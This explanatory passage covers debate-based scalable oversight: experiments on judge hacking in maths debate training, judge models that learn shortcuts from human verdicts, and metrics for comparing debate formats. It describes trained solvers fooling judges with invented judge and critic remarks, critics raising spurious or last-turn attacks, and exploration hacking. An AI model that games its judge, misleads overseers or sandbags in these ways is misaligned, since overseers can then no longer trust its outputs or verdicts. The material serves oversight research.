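The two-point gain is modest, but the table shows only each run's peak accuracy, and the larger benefit came after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy then fell while her reward kept rising, whereas with one it stayed near its peak. This matters because the team needed the correct answers to find the peak. Developers want to use debate on tasks whose answers they don't know, where they could not tell when to stop training.

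Some of this stability may come from slower learning rather than from Bob. To keep the two-player training steady, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. A model that learns more slowly will also take longer to hack its judge. The runs with a weakened judge are better evidence that the debate itself matters, because the judge stayed reliable for longer when Alice could answer her critic. With the standard judge, her rebuttal made no difference.

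### Measuring whether the judge still works

To see whether Alice was hacking the judge, the team tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With TP for right solutions accepted, TN for wrong ones rejected, FP for wrong ones accepted and FN for right ones rejected, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts carry no information. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.61. If the judge later accepts 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.20, while Alice's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96. The judge's accuracy falls only from 84% to 72%, so it is a weaker warning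 sign.

Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. About 90% of Alice's solutions contained remarks in the voice of the judge, or of Bob, who wasn't taking part, by the time training was 30% complete. By the 60% mark, almost all of them did. Meanwhile the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one late example, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible afterwards. Alice reasoned that any subset of the first seven letters might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 next. But letter 9 might already be finished, or it might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k earlier letters remain, there are k + 2 cases for letter 9, and adding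 these up over every possible subset gives 704. Alice's solution also included an imaginary Bob who could find no flaw and an imaginary judge who explained why 128 was correct, and the real judge accepted it.

With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and Alice did not develop these habits, though she still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had actually skipped. He also learned to quibble over the wording of questions, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, which sometimes earned him a vote or two but seldom a majority.

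Rules that existed only in the instructions had little effect when the reward favoured breaking them. Bob's standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But his reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution, and by the end he rarely conceded. Instructions that asked for the strongest case against Alice produced the same behaviour. Alice was told to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake, but she stopped doing so within about the first fifth of training and reached nearly the same peak accuracy as before.

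### Why only the critic had a word limit

Bob's critiques stayed within the word limit because the team deducted reward for each word over it. In early runs without the limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every question, since the judge favoured length. The team now thinks debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

Alice learns almost nothing if Bob wins nearly every debate. Suppose the judge accepts only 5% of her right solutions and 2% of her wrong ones. The better method from the earlier example would then add less than 0.01 to her reward. Even with eight votes, about two-thirds of her right solutions and 85% of her wrong ones would earn zero, so most rewards would not help the algorithm distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

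Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute Bob's advantage to the order of play. He reads Alice's solution and tailors his critique to it, while she has to write a solution that will survive any critique he might choose. Limiting Bob's critique to 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance, with similar results at each length. Alice's solution had no limit. This unequal rule offset Bob's advantage from going second, and an equal limit would have been worse, because few competition problems can be solved and explained in 150 words.

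The team tried other changes to the game, which did no better than leaving Bob out:

- In one version, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and picked the better. Alice hacked this judge faster, since it often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness.
- In another, Alice had to write short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.
- Allowing draws did not help in early runs, and neither did using a critic that never learned.

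The word limit may leave Bob unable to explain a subtle mistake. One hundred words were enough in a problem about the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. Alice used the boundary of a range to get about 15.86. Bob replied that the equation involved has only one real solution at that boundary, so no three real numbers can reach it. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected Alice's answer (the true minimum is about 15.97). That flaw was in a single step, but explaining a mistake spread across several nearly correct steps might take more than 100 words.

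A critic can know the truth and still struggle to convince the judge. In a separate test, the team rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, and he learned to do it. When it instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes may have been too noisy for Bob to learn from.

The word limit also did not make Bob honest. Limited to 150 words, he used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game. In one example he claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, but the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this behavior because they keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues a client's case regardless of guilt, but admit that his capital letters and demands for a verdict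 fall short of that ideal.

### A critic that exploited the judge

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, had a different outcome. They trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics before a weaker judge, and the proposer's solutions became more accurate. But the critic learned to win by raising spurious objections to correct solutions in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more of those solutions. In a version where the critic had the last turn, it learned to approve a solution at first and attack it at the end, when the proposer could no longer reply.

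Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of the questions. Before training, the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of their questions and tell right solutions from wrong ones, which is probably why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, and if its reward depends on rejections, it gains most from inventing errors. In the Google DeepMind study, the models had room to improve at both solving and criticising, so Bob could win more often by getting better at finding mistakes. That study also used stronger models and trained all their parameters. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most, or how much the critic's word limit contributed.

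Solutions could improve while verdicts got worse because what Alice learns depends on the gap between how often the judge accepts right solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose spurious attacks cut those rates from 80% and 40% to 40% and 10%. With 60% of solutions right, the judge's accuracy falls from 72% to 60%, but the gap only narrows from 40 points to 30, so Alice's incentive to get the mathematics right is still three-quarters as strong. Something similar happened when the Google DeepMind team told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. He invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed him, but Alice improved about as much as she did against an ordinary Bob.

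Spurious attacks do more damage if developers also use the verdicts to evaluate the solver or train another judge, because both uses require correct verdicts.

It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn. Brown-Cohen and Kenton cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026), which imitated training by picking the best of many attempts. Rounds of criticism helped, but optimising the critic added little. However, in the Google DeepMind team's early runs, a critic that never learned was no better than having no critic.

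### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Hacking might speed up because the solver becomes more capable than the judge, or because the judge is bad at judging. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges on grade-school word problems. There was no critic, and each judge read a solution and answered yes or no on whether it was correct.

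AUC measures a judge's quality before training. It is the probability that the judge scores a random right answer higher than a random wrong one. The table shows results for the smaller solver, which initially got 33% of unseen problems right. Each judge's cut-off was set to accept 80% of right answers at the start.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Solver's accuracy at step 150 |
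|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less by the solver in the end, with a correlation of −0.69 across all 12 solver-judge pairs. Across developers, a judge's size was a poor predictor of how badly it would be fooled. Three judges with seven or eight billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers.

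The evidence on how quickly solvers fool judges comes mainly from two comparisons that Wang chose in advance. In one, the smaller solver faced a judge 6.3 times its size, and the larger solver faced a judge 4.9 times its size. If a larger lead over the solver protected a judge, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. But its solver fooled it after 26 steps, while the second judge lasted 90. The other comparison went in the same direction. Twelve pairs are too few to separate the effect of a judge's quality from that of its lead. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, so the study provides little evidence about the case that matters for scalable oversight.

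The judges were fooled by readable solutions, not strange strings of text. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 3 more than Randy and Quincy 20 more than Peter. The larger solver correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer. A critic could expose that error in one short sentence, but Wang's experiment had no critic. Its judges also answered without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to fool.

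In a control run that rewarded the solvers for correct answers, the larger solver's accuracy rose by about five points, a gain that none of the judges produced. The smaller solver didn't reliably improve even in this run, so its lack of progress under the judges can't be attributed to them, though its steep falls in accuracy can.

### When a model learns to imitate the judge

People can't judge millions of training debates. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that people judge some of the debates and that a model trained to predict their verdicts judge the rest. This model could be weaker than the debaters, on the assumption that judging a debate is easier than taking part. Developers could check the model by comparing its verdicts with a person's on the same debates.

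Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on human verdicts collected by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. Fine-tuning made it more accurate and better calibrated. In the debates that produced those verdicts, both sides had the same rules for quoting.

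A model trained on verdicts from unequal debates would learn something different from one trained on verdicts from equal debates. For example, organisers might run eight debates between a person and an AI in which only the person can cite sources, and the human judge might not take this into account.

| Debate | Side that was right | Did the person cite a source? | Human judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
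| 1 | Person | Yes | Person |
| 2 | Person | Yes | Person |
| 3 | Person | Yes | Person |
| 4 | Person | No | AI |
| 5 | AI | Yes | Person |
| 6 | AI | Yes | Person |
| 7 | AI | No | AI |
| 8 | AI | No | AI |

Training teaches a judge model to predict the verdicts in the last column. The rule "the side that was right wins" predicts five of the eight. The rule "the side with a citation wins, and otherwise the AI wins" predicts all eight, so the model will learn that rule. The model will also pass the check that Irving and colleagues suggested, because it agrees with the human judge every time, including the three times she was wrong.

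The AI never cited anything in these debates, so they can't show whether citations help either side win or help only a person. This will matter if the organisers later let both sides cite and use the model to train the AI. If the model learned to favour any citation, the AI will gain by attaching a source to every claim, whether or not the source is relevant. If it learned to favour only a person's citations, the AI will gain nothing by citing sources and may do better by writing like a person.

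The model can also learn "the human side wins" directly. Suppose the developers save money by shortening the transcripts, and this removes the references. The only useful clue left may be which side was human. The human side won five of the eight debates, so the model's best prediction would then be a 62.5% chance that the human side wins, whatever the two sides argue.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who compared two anonymous answers by AI systems with web search. People preferred answers with more citations. On the study's normalised scale, a one-unit increase in citations that supported their claims was associated with about 33% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in irrelevant citations with about 31%. These are correlations, and the irrelevant citations may have come with other things that people liked. But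 a judge model learns from correlations, so one trained on these votes would reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one.

Verdicts can also depend on a text's stated author rather than its quality. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI models compared the literary style of passages written by people and by AI. They chose the AI's passage 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. Nahar and colleagues found that such labels hardly affected three AI models judging the logic of news comments, so the effect may depend on the task. A judge model trained on the style verdicts, with the labels left in, would probably learn to favour the side labelled human.

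Other shortcuts have no obvious connection to any rule. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for superficial features that predict which answer people chose in a benchmark of human preferences. In the mathematics questions, a teacherly opening predicted the choice better than correctness did, and in the factual questions, section headings predicted it. *DynaCF* (2026) warns that training can amplify such biases, because a model trained on a judge's verdicts learns to produce whatever the judge rewards.

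Continued training would not necessarily remove the error. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety argument that relies on continuing debate training while the system is in use, to stop its behaviour from drifting. They limit the argument to research questions on which they expect people's errors to be less systematic. A shortcut in a judge model is a systematic error, and further training against the same judge model would reinforce it.

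One remedy is to add ties to the data. If two answers are equally good but only one has a citation, labelling them a tie teaches the model that the citation alone doesn't make an answer better. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work by Moya and colleagues showing that training on ties reduces reliance on such features overall, and develops a way to choose the most useful ties when developers can collect only a few. In the invented dataset, debates 1 and 4 might make a good tie if the person argued equally well in both but had a source to cite in only one. However, someone has to judge that the two arguments are equally good, which is hard on the questions for which people want scalable oversight.

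## Separating the effect of a rule from the quality of an argument

Experimenters can estimate the effect of a rule without deciding whether the arguments in two debates are equally good, as they would have to do to label the debates a tie. They hold debates on the same questions with and without the rule, switch which side it restricts, and measure how the verdicts change.

### A crossed design

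To measure the effect of a ban on citing sources, an experimenter can choose questions whose answers she knows and debate each one in three versions: both sides may cite, only the side with the false answer may, or only the side with the true answer may. Each debater defends true answers half the time and speaks first half the time. With a person against an AI, this makes 12 kinds of debate, from two ways to assign the true answer, three versions of the rule and two speaking orders. A different person should debate each version of a question.

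To analyse the verdicts, she calls the side with the true answer A and fits the model

logit P(A wins) = α + βX.

- P(A wins) is the probability that the judge picks A.
- The logit turns a probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70% and −0.85 at 30%.
- X records who holds the advantage. It is +1 when only A's opponent is under the ban, −1 when only A is, and 0 when the rules are equal.
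- α is A's log-odds of winning under equal rules.
- β is the amount the rule adds to A's log-odds when it favours A, and subtracts when it favours the opponent. If β is 0, the rule makes no difference.

Since few people think in log-odds, she can convert the result into percentage points with

Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)],

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Δ is the average number of points that the rule moves verdicts towards the side it favours.

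Liu and colleagues fitted this model to the verdicts in their detective debates, with A as the side that spoke first, so α includes any advantage of speaking first. If A is instead the side with the true answer, α measures the advantage of being right.

The model assumes that a rule shifts the log-odds by the same amount whichever side it helps. This assumption fitted the detective debates badly. The fitted values, α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, imply that judges would pick the first speaker in 61% of debates without tricks, but they did so in 71%. The mismatch was detectable only because the experiment included such debates, which is a good reason to run an unrestricted baseline. When the assumption fails, the experimenter can estimate a separate effect for each side.

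### A worked example

These results are invented.

| Who may cite | X | True side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 0 | 70% |
| Only the false side | −1 | 55% |
| Only the true side | +1 | 80% |

The rule effect is half the difference between the two unequal versions, (80 − 55) / 2 = 12.5 points. The true side loses 15 points when it is under the ban, and the false side loses 10. These losses are closer in log-odds, where 55%, 70% and 80% are 0.20, 0.85 and 1.39. Fitting the two unequal versions gives α = 0.79 and β = 0.59, which predicts 69% under equal rules, close to the 70% in the table.

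Suppose an organiser holds a contest between a person and an AI of equal skill, in which only the person may cite sources. The AI has the true answer half the time. It wins 55% of its debates when it has the true answer, but only 20% when it has the false one, because its opponent then has both the truth and the sources. Its overall win rate is the mean of the two, 37.5%.

The AI's 37.5% win rate does not show that it argues badly, even though it converts to an Elo rating (the scale used for chess players) 89 points below its opponent's. Under equal rules, the AI would have won 70% of its debates with the true answer and 30% of the others, an average of 50%. The difference of 12.5 percentage points is the effect of the rules.

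Holding more debates under the same rules would not correct the mistake. To see why, add a term for skill:

logit P(A wins) = α + βX + γS.

S is +1 when the AI defends the true answer and −1 when the person does, and γ is the AI's advantage in skill. If only the person may ever cite, X is always the opposite of S. The formula then becomes α + (γ − β)S, so we can estimate γ − β from the verdicts, but not γ or β separately. An equally skilled AI under this ban (γ = 0, β = 0.59) would produce the same record as a weaker AI under equal rules (γ = −0.59). To separate the two effects, the organiser has to include debates in which both may cite, or in which only the AI may. For the same reason, Hackenburg and colleagues learned more from holding their AI to human length and speed than they could have from thousands of extra chats at full speed.

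To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 80%, an experimenter needs about 55 debates in each of the two unequal versions, with a different judge for each debate. If the true figures were 65% and 75%, she would need about 330 per version.

### What each measure can show

Three common measures react very differently to the organiser's contest.

| Measure | Both may cite | Only the person may cite |
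|---|---|---|
| AI's win rate | 50% | 37.5% |
| Judge accuracy | 70% | 67.5% |
| Truth advantage | 20 points | 17.5 points |

Judge accuracy barely changes, because the ban hurts the true side in half the debates and helps it in the other half. An organiser who looked only at accuracy would think the ban nearly harmless, although the AI loses one more debate in every eight because of it.

**Win rate** can be measured without knowing the correct answer. Researchers usually average it over both ways of assigning the answers to the debaters, as *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) does. Whether a higher win rate goes with more accurate verdicts depends on the format. Khan and colleagues rated 20 versions of four language models by how often they won. In debates, models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more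 persuasive models, so better debaters led to more accurate verdicts. In consultancy, judges were less accurate when the adviser won more often.

A win rate also does not measure the quality of arguments. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that models won more often when they defended their own opinions. But when another model compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated those against the debater's opinion as clearer and more relevant.

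Overall truth advantage gives no information beyond judge accuracy. It is more useful when calculated separately for each version of the rule. In the example, it is 20 points under equal rules, 30 when only the true side may cite, and 5 when only the false side may cite. The last figure shows how well the true side does when the rule favors its opponent. With α at 0.79, the true side would lose more often than it won if a rule with β above 0.79 favored the false side.

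**Calibration** is the match between a judge's confidence and how often she is right. Good calibration in one experiment doesn't guarantee it in another. High confidence was a useful sign that a judge was right in Carro and colleagues' debates between copies of Claude, but in the detective debates, the 107 judges who chose one of the top two of seven confidence levels were right less than half the time. Calibration can also help expose a hidden rule if the experimenter checks it separately for each version of the debate. For example, a judge who doesn't know that the AI isn't allowed to cite sources will be too confident whenever she picks the person.

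A change of opinion shows that a debate had an effect, but not whether the effect was good. In the COVID-19 study, judges changed their answers more often after a consultancy (35% of sessions for sceptics and 38% for mainstream judges) than after a debate (28% and 24%), but debates moved more of them towards the truth. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* therefore also reports a signed measure, which counts a change in confidence as positive if it goes towards the right answer. Debate moved both groups about 15 points towards the right answer. Consultancy moved sceptics 7 points towards it and mainstream judges 13 points away from it.

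When a motion has no right answer, changes in judges' opinions can't be scored as moving toward or away from it. Measuring those changes may then add little information beyond the win rate, since opinion change tended to follow the verdict in Belluzzo and colleagues' Oxford-style debates.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare formats. They imagine a format called OpenTrust, in which an AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, so the judge's accuracy under OpenTrust would also be above 90%. But the judge would believe a wrong answer just as readily, so the format provides no oversight.

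Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better an AI does under a format by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The experimenter runs the format twice on each question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability T. In the other run it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability F. The score is

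ln T − ln F.

If T is 0.8 and F is 0.6, the score is 0.29. T and F come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. In OpenTrust, for example, both are 1 and the score is 0. They must add up to 1 only in a debate between identical copies that speak simultaneously. The judge then reads the same transcript in both runs, so F is 1 − T and the score is the log-odds of the true answer.

Because a logarithm becomes infinite when a judge gives a probability of zero, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report a version based on the Brier score. Their version simplifies to 2(T − F) and ranges from −2 to 2. They tested it on 100 of the mathematics problems, each paired with a plausible wrong answer. The debaters and advisers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, some with a calculator. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had no calculator.

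| Format | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge decides without hearing anyone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but its lead over the unaided judge was small. The scores correspond to the judge giving the true answer an average probability of about 81% without help and 86% after the best version of debate. Neither the length of the debate nor the choice between simultaneous and sequential turns made a significant difference. The experiment used easy problems and weak models, so it provides little evidence about harder problems.

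More strikingly, consultancy scored far worse than the single-argument format, even though it lets the judge question the adviser. The researchers suspect that this exchange lets the adviser manipulate the judge. If so, the weakness may be specific to GPT-4o mini, the only judge they tested. Rankings can also change with the judge, as they did when Jiang and colleagues compared debate with cooperation.

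Researchers disagree about what to compare debate with. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to open consultancy, which Recchia and colleagues recommend, because its results depend on today's models mostly choosing right answers, which future models may not do. Open consultancy shows whether a debate improves on trusting current models, while the agent score difference shows whether a format would still reward the truth if a model had no tendency to give true answers.

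By this measure, a rule can also badly distort a win rate while doing much less harm to training. The table applies the measure to the invented citation ban, assuming that the judge's probabilities equal the win rates in the example.

| Who may not cite | T | F | ln T − ln F | 2(T − F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The AI | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| The AI's opponent | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

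The ban on the AI cuts its win rate by a quarter but lowers the Brier version only from 0.80 to 0.70. The logarithmic version rises, because the judge is now 2.75 times as likely to believe the AI when it is right as when it is wrong, up from 2.33 times. The ban therefore weakens the incentive to tell the truth under the Brier version but strengthens it under the logarithmic version. The Brier version is the better guide when the training reward is the judge's probability or a share of votes, as in the mathematics training at Google DeepMind, because the AI then gains T − F by being right. A published ranking of formats should state which version it uses.

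### What the measures can't reach

When a question has no known answer, nobody can calculate accuracy, truth advantage or the agent score difference. Researchers can still estimate the rule effect, β, because it depends only on which side held the advantage. For example, a researcher could run the crossed design on a motion about preschool subsidies, with A as the side in favour, and learn the size of a citation ban's effect in points, but not whether the ban made the verdicts better or worse.

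Arguments that no judge can check are a harder problem. To score a verdict, the experimenter needs the right answer, for example from a textbook, a program or a story she has read. So she can only test questions that somebody can already settle, and good results on them may not carry over to questions that nobody can. Obfuscated arguments are worse, because a better judge wouldn't help. Li and colleagues offer a proof instead of a measurement, but it covers only arguments that still hold when they contain some errors.

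Debates also don't test how an AI behaves when nobody argues back. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a company releases a model, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, a setup called a consultancy. A model may have learned to be honest by facing opponents and stayed that way, or it may be honest only when it expects an opponent to reply, and debate scores fit both possibilities. The safety argument that Buhl and colleagues sketch relies partly on keeping a few dishonest answers from doing much harm. Their research system works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the developers regularly reset.

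Finally, experimenters measure only the tactics their debaters use. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their liars are models instructed to defend a wrong answer, and may not resemble a model with its own reasons to deceive. They also report averages, and suggest that future work look at the worst cases, since one successful lie about a piece of code could cause a disaster. New tactics can appear during training, as they did when Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a solver without a critic, so a rule effect of 12.5 points measured beforehand could be 30 points by the end.

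A model might avoid trying a winning tactic so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest a partial test in which developers freeze the solver, keep training its critic, and see whether the solver's reward falls. If the reward hardly falls, the solver probably wasn't holding back a better defence. They say nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a solver isn't holding back.

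### A checklist for reporting the rules

A reader can separate a rule's effect from a debater's skill only if the organisers publish the rules, and researchers often leave out such details. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) checked language-technology papers from 2023 to 2025 for 20 basic facts about how people evaluated long texts. Important facts were often missing, even though a vague mention counted.

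*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models on chemical and biological risks, asks developers who compare a model with people to describe how they recruited them and how the human and AI tests differed. Liu and colleagues' blueprint for debate data says to include the medium, prompts, evidence, speaking roles and judges' reasons. They also require that human debaters know they face an AI and consent to it, so organisers can hide the AI's identity from the judges but not from its opponent.

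For a debate between a person and an AI, a report should give:

- **Question:** the exact wording, and how the organisers know the right answer, if there is one.
- **Debaters:** the AI's version and full instructions, and the person's experience, preparation time and pay.
- **Limits:** speech or text, the time and word limits for each side, and how much each side actually said.
- **Evidence:** what each side could consult and cite, whether the AI could search the internet, and who checked the quotations.
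- **Roles:** who chose the sides, who spoke first and last, and who wins if the judge can't decide.
- **Conduct:** which arguments the rules forbade, and how the organisers enforced this on each side.
- **Judges:** how many there were, their expertise and earlier opinions, their reasons, and whether they knew the rules and which debater was the AI.
- **Results:** the number of wins for each combination of true side, restricted side and speaking order, including the debates without restrictions.
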